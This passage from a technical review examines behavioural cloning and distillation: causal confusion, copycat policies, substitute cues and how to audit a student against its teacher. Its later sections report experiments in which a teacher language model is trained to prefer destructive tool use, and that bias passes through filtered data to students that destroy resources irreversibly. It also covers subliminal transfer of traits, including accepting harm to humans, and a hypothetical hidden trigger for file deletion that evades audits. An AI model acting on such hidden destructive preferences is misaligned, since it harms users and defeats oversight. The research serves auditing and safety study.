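Two hundred frames in blocks of ten provide only as much evidence as 20 independent frames. More evidence is lost when a feature stays fixed for a whole episode, like the position of the coin in a CoinRun level. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) trained students on 20,000 samples from 40 episodes. If 2% of episodes like these contained a conflict that lasted from start to finish, the chance of recording no conflicts in 40 episodes would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

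A few examples in which the cue and the goal conflict may not be enough to correct the student. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, then trained others with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, but these agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

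This estimate generously assumes that one conflict between the rules is always enough for the student to learn which one the teacher uses. With 100 independent states, the student then learns the teacher's rule in 87% of cases and whichever rule is easier in the other 13%. If the ball rule is easier, an audit of the student would falsely clear a teacher that uses the paddle rule 13% of the time; if the paddle rule is easier, it would raise a false alarm about a teacher that uses the ball rule at the same rate.

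Held-out error does little to reveal the problem in either case. A student with the wrong rule still agrees with its teacher on 98% of held-out states on average, and it has a 13% chance of agreeing on all of 100 independent test states. A student that has learned the right rule but makes unrelated mistakes in 3% of states agrees on 97%. A developer who keeps the student with the lower held-out error would therefore usually keep the one with the wrong rule.

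### Observing a feature and setting it

Statisticians distinguish two quantities that are easy to confuse in this example. The first, p(action | feature), is how often the teacher takes the action in recorded states where the feature has a given value. The second, p(action | do(feature)), is how often the teacher would take it if someone set the feature to that value. In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, "do" removes every arrow that points into the feature, so the feature no longer depends on whatever normally determines it.

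In Pong, let the feature be that the opponent's paddle is higher than the player's, and suppose the ball is above the player's paddle half the time.

| Probability that the teacher moves up | Ball-rule teacher | Paddle-rule teacher |
|---|---|---|
| when the opponent's paddle is seen to be higher | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| when someone sets the opponent's paddle higher | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The recorded probabilities differ by two percentage points and the interventional ones by fifty. For a single feature, the recorded and interventional probabilities are equal if the feature varies independently of everything else that affects the teacher's action. This condition fails in an ordinary game because the opponent follows the ball.

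The condition is easier to meet for the whole observation. If the student receives everything the teacher used, p(action | observation) equals p(action | do(observation)) for every observation that occurs. Spencer and colleagues point out that cloning then recovers the teacher's policy, given unlimited data that include every state. Causal confusion is a student's reliance on a feature that correlates with the teacher's actions but does not cause them, and this result is one reason they dispute that it is a causal problem at all. The requirement that the data include every state is hard to meet in an audit, because a state with the opponent hidden never occurs in ordinary play.

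De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a student and teacher rely on the same features if they agree on the interventional quantity p(action | do(observation)) for every observation and action. An auditor who established this agreement would know that the student had neither dropped nor added a cue.

Statistical tests for causes can't reliably identify the teacher's cues from recordings. De Haan and colleagues tried one on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The state contained two features that the teacher used and a record of its previous action, which it did not use. All three correlated with the teacher's next action. The test measures how much information a feature carries about the action once the previous state and action are known. None of the three carried more than 0.03 bits, so the test wrongly indicated that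 the teacher used none of them. The previous state and action exactly determine the two features the teacher did use, so those features add no further information. Many environments have features like these, and the test fails in them even with unlimited recordings.

### What action probabilities add

A developer who can record the teacher's probabilities learns more from each state. In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) calculated the size of this gain for a student that must learn the teacher's probabilities for A possible actions on each of S possible inputs. The table omits constant factors and uses S = 1,000, A = 10 and n = 1,000,000 recorded samples.

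| What each sample records | Error shrinks in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the action only | √(SA/n) | 0.1 |
| the action and its probability | SA/n | 0.01 |
| the probabilities of all actions | S/n | 0.001 |

The case in the middle row requires a suitable loss. Zhao and Zhu found that a simple adaptation of the usual log loss leaves the student biased no matter how many samples there are.

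These rates describe how precisely a student copies its teacher on inputs that occur. Probabilities can also help identify a cue, because they may vary where the moves do not. Suppose the opponent's paddle is at the same height in two Pong states, but the ball is slightly above the player's paddle in the first and far above it in the second. Both rules produce "up" in both states, so a log of moves shows no difference. But a teacher using the ball rule might give "up" a probability of 0.80 in the first state and 0.95 in the second, while a teacher using the paddle rule would give it the same probability in both. The ball and the opponent's paddle are rarely at the same height, so probabilities could separate the two rules in many states where the moves agree.

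The teacher's action probabilities add nothing to its recorded actions if it gives probability 1 to every move it makes. They also cannot show which of two features the teacher follows if the two never vary independently, such as the coin and the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun's training.

### A student that sees less than its teacher

So far the student has received everything its teacher used, but often it receives less. A robot's teacher may get exact positions from a simulator while the student gets camera images, or a log may leave out some of what a human teacher saw and heard. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car with no microphone, trained on recordings of drivers who react to horns. The car may learn to associate those reactions with something visible instead.

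Song and colleagues measure how much the student is missing with a quantity called decodability error. At each step, the student's belief is the probability of every possible hidden state, given all that the student has observed and done. The decodability error at step t is

εₜ = average of (1 − the largest probability in the belief)

The error is the chance that the best guess about the hidden state is wrong. If the student can always narrow the hidden state down to two possibilities with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.1.

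Song and colleagues proved a bound for an ideal student that draws a hidden state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do in that state. The probability of any event in an episode differs between this student and its teacher by at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). With an error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the limit is 0.2, so a teacher could misbehave in 20% of its episodes and this student in none without violating the bound.

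A longer memory can reduce the error, depending on how the hidden state changes. Song and colleagues studied a model in which each observation is misleading with a probability of at most δ. If the hidden state changes deterministically, evidence about it accumulates, and the ideal student's total shortfall stays proportional to δ regardless of the episode's length. If the state changes at random, old observations stop being useful. For this case, they constructed an environment in which every student differs from the best teacher by an amount proportional to δT, up to a ceiling, however long its memory. In simulations of a walking humanoid with random noise added to its movements, students trained with DAgger did no better when they saw more past frames.

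Missing information matters only if the teacher would act on it. Suppose a student can't tell two equally likely states apart. Its decodability error is 0.5, but if the teacher makes the same move in both, the student can copy that move perfectly. Song and colleagues therefore define a second measure, action-prediction error, which uses the probability of the teacher's most likely action instead of the probability of the most likely hidden state. They found that teachers trained with extra noise in their movements sometimes had a lower action-prediction error and produced better students. This is a drawback for an audit if the extra noise changes the teacher's cues, because the student then copies a different agent from the one in question.

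### Substitute cues

A Pong student whose input leaves out the ball can still match 98% of the moves of a teacher that follows the ball, by following the opponent's paddle instead. The student will then fail the audit that hides the opponent, which raises a false alarm about the teacher. More data would make this false alarm more certain. If instead the teacher follows the opponent's paddle and the student's input leaves out the opponent, the student will learn to follow the ball and pass the audit, which falsely clears the teacher.

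Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested a substitute of this kind. Their teacher steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze and could see which way the robot faced. The students instead had a compass that the wind disturbed. While the wind followed the same pattern as in the recordings, three kinds of student that used the compass earned about as much reward as versions that ignored it, and sometimes more. When the pattern changed, every student that used the compass, including ordinary clones, failed in every run. Clones trained without the compass reached the goal in 78% of runs in a medium maze and 40% in a large one, compared with 88% and 56% for the teacher.

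Tagor and colleagues knew the compass was unsafe because they had built the environment and had its causal diagram. An auditor without this diagram can't tell from performance under the original wind which students depend on the compass. Removing the compass makes the student safer, but the student still can't reproduce the teacher's response to its own direction.

A language model can also learn through on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that sees a worked solution hidden from the student. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such a teacher recovered from a failed start in 77% of cases, against the student's 37%. When the teacher was given an unrelated solution, its rate fell to 32%, so the advantage came from the solution's content. Under the loss used in that paper, the best student matches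 the teacher's probabilities averaged over the possible hidden solutions. According to *DAPD* (2026), the training also encourages students to make confident predictions without the information that would support them.

A student that learns its teacher's average behaviour can copy an action without copying the cue that triggers it. Suppose a teacher deletes files whenever it receives an instruction that mentions disk space, the log omits these instructions, and they occur in 5% of otherwise identical situations. A student that learns the average and samples its actions will delete files at random in 5% of those situations, so an auditor would find the deletions but not what triggered them in the teacher.

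### When the teacher's policy can be recovered

Whether a student can make up for missing information depends on how that information affects the rest of the environment. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, gave a test that uses a causal diagram to determine whether imitation is feasible from the diagram and recordings. But their aim is a student that performs well, and a student can do that without using its teacher's cues.

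Shao and colleagues try to get closer to the teacher's actual policy. They separate hidden information that the teacher sees from noise that neither teacher nor student sees. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about seasons and events that the data leave out, while fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the experts, also change the recorded prices. The recorded action is the sum of two parts:

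recorded action = teacher's choice + noise

The student can't see the season, so the best it can do is predict the teacher's average choice given the history so far. Ordinary cloning instead predicts the average recorded action, which includes the average noise given that history. If the noise affected both the recent history and the current action, this average isn't zero, and more data doesn't remove it.

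Shao and colleagues showed that recovery is possible under two assumptions. The noise must simply add to the action, and its effects must die out within a known number of steps, k. History from at least k steps ago is then unrelated to the current noise but still helps predict the current situation. The method selects a policy whose errors average to zero given that older history, so the noise cancels out. In the pricing task and three simulated robot tasks, this matched the teacher more closely than ordinary cloning did. In the pricing task, the advantage over a method that ignored the season had almost disappeared at k = 20, because history that old is a weak predictor of the current season.

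Auditors usually can't confirm k from the data, and Shao and colleagues warn that in healthcare the noise is often not additive. Even when k is correct and the noise is additive, the method recovers only the teacher's average choice given the history. Two teachers that respond to different hidden features can have the same average, and the method would then produce the same student for both.

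## Experiments in which the student adds a cue

Recordings often allow a student to rely on a feature that its teacher never used. The cleanest way to show this is to add such a feature deliberately. Researchers record a teacher that does not use the feature, then train one student on the recorded observations with the feature added and another on the same observations without it. Both students copy the same actions, so if only the student with the extra feature fails, the copying introduced the fault.

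### The previous action as a planted cue

De Haan and colleagues introduced causal confusion with the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One student sees the road and the dashboard, while another sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings of the driver well. On the road, the student that can't see the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only when the light is already on. The light predicts braking well in the recordings because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. But the light is an effect of braking, so a student that waits for it will never start to brake.

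Their experiments added a similar feature, the teacher's previous action, to five tasks: MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the researchers drew the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. In the other two, they added it to the student's list of measurements and gave the comparison student random noise in its place. The students had identical networks and learned from the same recordings.

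Every student reached a held-out error close to zero. Students that were not given the previous action as input earned rewards that approached the teacher's as the number of recordings grew. Students that were given it needed many more recordings to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the student given the previous action had the lower held-out loss but played worse.

The planted feature did not cause this harm in students trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). This method runs the student in the environment and trains it to produce behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the teacher's. GAIL's learning curves were about the same with and without the previous action, although it needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper and never rose above chance on the Atari games. The difference suggests that students rely on the cue mainly when they learn from recordings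 alone.

### Driving with a memory

Experimenters don't need to plant the feature in driving data, because a car's recent path already shows what its driver has just been doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two students to clone a driving policy in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both students saw the road from above, and one also received the car's recent positions.

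| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the recorded actions. The student with history predicted them better than the student without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so they would be weak evidence on their own, but the student with history did worse on all three driving measures.

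These figures are consistent with an added cue but do not prove that there was one. They do not include a test in which someone changed the car's recent path by hand and watched how the student and the teacher responded. The teacher may also have used the recent path, and the student may have used it badly.

### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many such failures to the student repeating the previous action. In its example of a car waiting at a red light, a student that always does this is wrong only once in the recording, when the light turns green and the teacher drives off.

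Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 moments and the teacher switches between braking and accelerating ten times. A copycat that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the switches, so its held-out error is 1%. It recovers after each switch because its input is always the teacher's previous action. After deployment, its input is its own previous action, so a copycat that starts by braking will brake forever.

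Wen and colleagues expected this problem wherever the teacher's successive actions are strongly correlated and the student can work out the previous action from its observations. They tested six simulated robots, with teachers that had learned from full information and students that saw only the robots' joint positions at the last two moments. The student needs the change between these positions to work out the speed, but it can also use that change to work out the action just taken.

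To detect copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once for the teacher and once for the student. The student's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks, with an error about eight times lower than the teacher's in Hopper and 38 times lower in Humanoid. Students whose actions were unusually predictable tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some copies of a running robot never started to move, much like Cowling's robot arm.

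An auditor can run this test with recordings of the teacher and trial runs of the student, without querying the teacher. But predictable actions do not prove that the student relies on its previous action, because a robot that stands still for any reason is also easy to predict.

Their remedy gives stronger evidence, because it removes the suspected information and measures what happens. The student first compresses its observations into a summary, then chooses an action from the summary. A second network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the same summary. Training minimises:

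error on the current action + λ × (information kept in the summary) − α × (adversary's error on the previous action)

The weights λ and α set how much the second and third terms count. Because of the minus sign, the student is trained to make the adversary fail. The adversary also receives the current action. Otherwise, training would push the student to discard what the current and previous actions have in common, and it would lose information it needs to choose well.

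| Task | Student, one moment | Student, two moments | Two moments with the remedy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

The remedy raised the average reward in every task, although the Humanoid student still scored far below its teacher. Observing a second moment helped the ordinary student in five of the six tasks, so extra information does not always make a clone worse. In these tasks, the benefit of knowing the speed usually outweighed the harm from copying.

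Held-out error again ranked the students incorrectly. In Hopper, a student trained with a version of the remedy that used only the adversary had more than ten times the ordinary student's held-out error, but scored 683 points to the ordinary student's 293. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement in tasks where the student's input is images.

A related failure in self-driving is inertia, in which a car stops and then stays stopped. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) compressed each image into 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's speed. In a simulator, this reduced the rate of inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. This improvement in the student's driving does not show that the teacher used those two variables.

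### Dropping whole objects from the image

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) addresses the problem in images with a method called OREO. OREO first trains a network to divide each image into a grid and label every cell with one of 512 codes. Cells that show the same kind of object, such as a paddle or part of the background, tend to receive the same or similar codes. While the student trains, OREO repeatedly selects each code with probability 0.5 and blanks out every cell that has a selected code. This removes whole objects from the image, so the student can't depend on any single one.

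The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. They scored each student on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's result.

| | Ordinary clone | OREO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score over 27 games | 73.2% | 105.6% |
| Median score over 27 games | 44.1% | 51.2% |
| Points in Pong (from −21 to 21) | 3.2 | 14.2 |

OREO beat the ordinary clone in 25 of the games and did worse in Asterix and Breakout. The mean rose much more than the median, so a few large gains account for much of the improvement. Dropping individual network units instead of blanking out whole objects gave a lower mean of 79.0%. In a driving simulator, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on one-turn routes and from 16.9% to 35.7% on full navigation.

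The same paper also describes a cue that nobody planted, the score at the top of the Pong screen. Students trained on ordinary screens played badly when the researchers masked the score. Students trained on masked screens played well on both kinds, so good play did not require the score. The researchers did not repeat this intervention on the teacher, which had learned from ordinary screens. Unlike the result for the planted number, this result therefore does not show whether the students added the cue or inherited it.

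OREO could also lead an auditor to a false clearance. If a Pong teacher uses the paddle rule, OREO often hides the opponent's paddle from the student during training, which pushes the student to use the ball as well. Wen and colleagues' adversary carries a similar risk if the teacher actually depends on its previous action.

### Robots that remember

Whether a student copies its past too much depends partly on how it produces actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the predictability test to two types of student on three simulated robot tasks. They divided the error in predicting the teacher's actions by the error in predicting the student's, so a ratio above 1 indicates copying.

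Regression students, which output a single best estimate of the action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion students, which start with random noise and refine it into an action, had ratios far below 1. Their actions depended less on earlier ones than the teacher's did, so they may have dropped a cue instead of adding one, although random variation in the generated actions could also lower the ratio. However, when Torne and colleagues trained diffusion students to predict their past actions along with their future ones, the ratio came close to 1 and the average success rate roughly tripled. An auditor therefore can't assume that every clone depends on its earlier actions more than its teacher does.

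In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined what robot students learn from long histories. In one simulated task, the robot had to enter a seven-digit password on nine buttons whose positions changed in every episode. The password contained repeated digits, so the robot had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers measured how well a classifier could predict this count from the student's internal features.

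For students that predicted ten actions at a time, the classifier's error was 7.2 times higher on the students' own episodes than on the teacher's. For students that predicted 50, it was 2.9 times higher. The longer predictions also improved success substantially, but they made little difference to a student that received the hidden information directly, so they seem to have helped mainly with using history.

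The researchers then trained the student explicitly to represent the correct count. The count became more accurate on held-out recordings of the teacher, but on the student's own episodes its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The student had apparently learned to infer the count from details that accompanied it only in the teacher's recordings.

Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and recordings of skilled operators contain few mistakes and recoveries. In their method, another model picks out a few key moments from the history, such as each button press, and the student receives only those. Its input is then similar after a fumbled attempt and a smooth one. Students trained this way succeeded more often, but the researchers did not identify which details had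 misled the ordinary students.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a description of its task, a record of what it has done and its current situation. The situation often makes the next step easy to predict. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf will usually put the book on the shelf, so a student can learn to predict this step without checking whether the task calls for it.

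To test this, in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on recorded episodes from three text-based environments covering household chores, science experiments and online shopping. At several points in training, they kept the situation fixed but changed the task so that the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the recorded agent had chosen a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on.

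The models' attention to the task description also fell, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention is weaker evidence than the replacement test, because a model can get information about the task through later words. Training a model to restate the task before acting didn't solve the problem. One such model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

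Their remedy penalises training that makes the recorded response less dependent on the task. For each example, it compares the loss under the original task with the loss under a similar but different task, and adds a penalty if the ratio between them falls below its value at the start of training. For the model Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. Using a random task for the comparison instead of a similar one gave almost no benefit, perhaps because the recorded response was already unlikely under an unrelated task.

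These tests compare each student with its earlier version, not with its teacher, so they do not establish that the student added the cue, since the teacher might follow the situation in the same way. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task with "xxxx" and allowed models to ask for clarification, GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in the household environment and 94.6% in the shopping environment. In household situations that suggested a particular next step, it acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% where a choice remained open. A student cloned from a teacher like this could inherit the habit. Reinforcement learning also made one smaller model repeat unsuitable actions more often, so cloning is not the only possible source.

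### Causal confusion or too little data?

Spencer and colleagues accept that these failures happen but dispute the explanation. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes an irrelevant feature correlate with the teacher's next action. Spencer and colleagues reply that the experiments contain no true confounder, because every relevant variable is observed. They attribute the failures to limited data or a misspecified student. Feedback makes the failures worse, because the student makes most of its mistakes where a convenient feature fails, and those mistakes change what it sees next.

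They also found that ordinary cloning did well on standard benchmarks, with most students coming close to their teachers after 25 recorded episodes. The last column of this table shows the results of adding the previous action to the student's input.

| Task | Teacher's reward | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
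| HalfCheetah | 4515 | 4388 | 4338 |
| Walker2d | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |
| Ant | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |

In MountainCar, one of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the previous action did no harm. Spencer and colleagues say that stronger optimisation and different model classes gave reasonable results where earlier papers had reported poor ones. The previous action was associated with lower average rewards in Walker2d and Ant, but results varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain. Spencer and colleagues did not test Atari games or tasks with hidden information, so their results do not overturn the Pong experiment or Wen and colleagues' findings.

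Spencer and colleagues are right that the word "confounding" does not fit a fully observed task. The practical side of their explanation also has support, since some of de Haan and colleagues' students caught up when they had many more recordings, and Sobol Mark and colleagues traced their failures to poor coverage. Spencer and colleagues also concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if a real confounder is hidden.

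But the term "limited data" can mislead, because more recordings often won't solve the problem. Their argument requires the recordings to include every state, and good driving hardly ever includes a brake light that stays on for ten seconds on an empty road, however much of it a developer records. In eight games with the planted number, OREO kept its advantage over ordinary cloning as the number of recorded episodes rose from 5 to 50, although 50 episodes is still far from unlimited. De Haan and colleagues are right that a low held-out error does not show which feature the student uses, and that someone has to change the feature to find out.

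Under both explanations, the fault lies in the combination of recordings and student, so a student's failure is not yet evidence against its teacher. An auditor can start by comparing the two models' inputs. If the student relies on a feature that the teacher had no access to, even indirectly, the student added that cue. If both models receive the feature, the auditor can train further students on more recordings or with a different design. The student probably added the cue if it fades as the recordings become more varied, but a cue that persists could be inherited or added, and only testing the teacher can settle which.

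An added cue can also stop the student from responding to one of the teacher's cues. For example, the teacher described earlier deletes files when an instruction mentions disk space. If its student has learned to continue whatever it was doing before, the student may ignore the instruction and pass the audit.

### A new behaviour without a new cue

A student can also behave in ways its teacher never did even when it relies on no new feature. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (July 2026), Al-Tamari and Kadour copied a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart by applying smoothly varying forces. The student was a decision tree at most seven tests deep, so it could choose among no more than 128 fixed forces.

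The researchers added noise to the teacher's actions while recording, so that the data included recoveries from near-failures. The resulting tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the teacher's perfect score. But it switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, which the teacher did not do. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could wear out real machinery. The reward counted only the steps during which the pole stayed up, so the switching did not lower the tree's score.

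The tree's design is enough to explain the switching. Each leaf of the tree outputs one fixed force, so a tiny change in the pole's angle can switch the push from left to right. The pole then moves back across the threshold and the force reverses again. A smooth controller can make a gentle correction at the same angle. Because the student's model class could not represent the teacher exactly, the new behaviour can appear even if both models use the same features.

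The researchers gave the tree one extra input, "pole urgency", which combines the pole's angle with its speed of rotation. The teacher already received both quantities, so the input added no new information. To find out whether the tree had added a cue, someone would have to change one measurement at a time, such as the cart's position, and compare the tree's response with the teacher's. The comparison should cover many states, because near one of the tree's thresholds a small change can reverse the force and make a minor feature look decisive.

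## Experiments in which the student inherits or drops the teacher's bias

A student can also inherit a fault that its teacher really has, even when the fault is not visible in the recordings. Dang and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving a teacher a bias, filtering visible traces of it out of the training data, and measuring how much of the bias reached the student.

### A teacher that prefers to delete

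The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. The researchers trained it on 150 tasks, each paired with a one-line plan that used a deletion tool, for instance to remove an account that was posting spam. It then chose deletion on more than 80% of similar tasks.

The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks that never called for deletion, such as reading files or generating reports. Some of these plans still showed its bias. Asked to record the outcome of an incident review, it once planned to delete the review file. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "wipe", "clean" and "discard", and trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on the rest. They ran this process with three random seeds, and the filter left 64, 245 and 127 plans.

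The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Each offered both destructive tools and neutral ones, such as archiving a file or suspending an account. The researchers recorded the first action each student chose, ignoring steps that only gathered information.

Across 1,500 trials, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama model. The three students' individual rates were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When the researchers retrained the 8.8% student without one of the plans in its training data, its rate rose to 27.8%. An audit of one student could therefore badly misjudge how much of a teacher's bias students usually inherit. A widely repeated result, 100% against 5%, comes from the first version of the paper, and the researchers found smaller effects when they expanded the test from 20 tasks to 100.

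They also tried other pairs of models:

| Teacher | Student | Destructive first choices before distillation | After distillation, mean | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 8.8% to 59.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 0.0% to 28.0% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 3.6% to 37.4% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 2.2% to 16.0% |
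| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 5.2% to 22.6% |

The mean rose for every pair, but three of the 15 students ended below their starting point. Larger models inherited the bias too. The rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% when the teacher and student both had 14 billion parameters, and from 6.6% to 22.8% when both had 32 billion.

Despite their bias, the main students scored about as well as the original model on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students made destructive choices in only 0% to 3% of trials in almost every condition. An auditor who checked only whether students obey prohibitions would probably miss the bias.

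The number of available tools also affects what an audit can detect. With only one neutral alternative, the original model chose destruction 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%, so the two looked similar. With five alternatives, the original model's rate fell to 9.2% and the student's to 49.9%.

### Separating the bias from the format

Part of the 35.5% came from the length of the teacher's plans rather than from a preference for deletion. The biased teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long and usually contained one tool call, while the original model's plans were about 65 words long and contained three or four. A student trained on short plans learns to commit to one action immediately. If that action is destructive, a test that scores the first action counts it against the student.

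Dang and colleagues used two controls to measure this effect. They trained the random control's teacher on random harmless tasks, and the format-matched control's teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Both teachers wrote short plans. Their students made destructive first choices in 16.4% of trials for the random control and 6.9% for the format-matched control. Training on a harmless teacher's short plans was therefore enough to raise the rate well above 1.2%.

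The researchers then built an environment in which tool calls took effect. The agent had up to eight turns, saw the result of each call, and could look things up without affecting its score.

| Agent | Destructive first choice | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random control | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched control | 4.9% | 11.2% |
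| Student of the biased teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Once the agents could investigate before acting, both control students made destructive first choices almost as rarely as the original model. The biased teacher's student still made them at a rate 20 points higher than the format-matched control, and a third of its episodes ended with at least one resource irreversibly destroyed. The 20-point gap is the best evidence that the student inherited the bias itself, because the training format can't explain it.

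The evidence from TerminalBench, a benchmark of shell tasks, is much weaker. The teacher's bias was to use the command "chmod 777", which gives every user full access to a file. Dang and colleagues replaced every such command in the training data with a more restrictive one. The student still used the permissive version first on 2 of the 26 tasks in which it changed permissions, while the original model did so on none of 85 such tasks. The researchers ran only one evaluation seed, say they cannot distinguish this result from noise, and do not base their claim on it.

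### What carried the bias

Dang and colleagues could not identify which feature of the filtered plans transmitted the bias. They ruled out the short style because the control teachers wrote in the same style. The students also cannot have learned the bias from the tools used in the plans. The biased teacher's remaining plans used slightly less consequential tools than the format-matched control's did, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious.

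The filter itself may have passed on some information about the teacher's bias. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the teacher's plans in the three runs, so the remaining tasks were not a random selection. For example, if a teacher mostly deletes when a task concerns accounts, the filtered data will contain few tasks about accounts. Someone who checked the remaining plans one by one would find nothing wrong with them. But the filter removed far less from the larger models' data, and the bias still transferred.

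Checking the plans individually failed in practice. Another language model read all 1,200 plans from the biased teachers and flagged any hint of destruction. It removed one plan, and the students trained on the remaining data averaged 41.8%, no better than before filtering.

The training text may contain no trace of the bias that the student inherits. Training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and Dang and colleagues suggest that models with similar parameters may share behaviours that never appear in that text.

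### Subliminal learning

Research on subliminal learning supports this possibility. Cloud and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for the transfer of a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains more than numbers and separators, then train the student on the remaining replies without the instruction. The student sometimes says cats when asked for its favourite animal.

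Cloud and colleagues found that a student picks up its teacher's trait when both come from the same base model but not when their bases differ. Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported no transfer of three animal preferences between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% accuracy, while one with a different base scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

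The condition seems less strict when the training data cover many subjects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that traits can pass between different models in that case. Dang and colleagues' experiment with a Llama teacher and a Qwen student supports this only weakly. The Qwen student's rate of destructive choices rose by 9.3 points, but the random control alone had raised a Llama student's rate by 15.2 points.

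Tang and Yen (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Imprinting*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm when this helped it reach its goals, and another to avoid the risk. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers trained students on only the correct answers, then tested them in scenarios where an agent must choose between its objective and human safety. A student based on IBM's Granite avoided harm in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, but in only 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the pattern was weaker and the two Granite students barely differed.

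Part of the signal was in divergence tokens, the words in an answer where the two teachers would have chosen differently. These made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen excluded them from training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5. Excluding the same number of other words did not shrink the gap.

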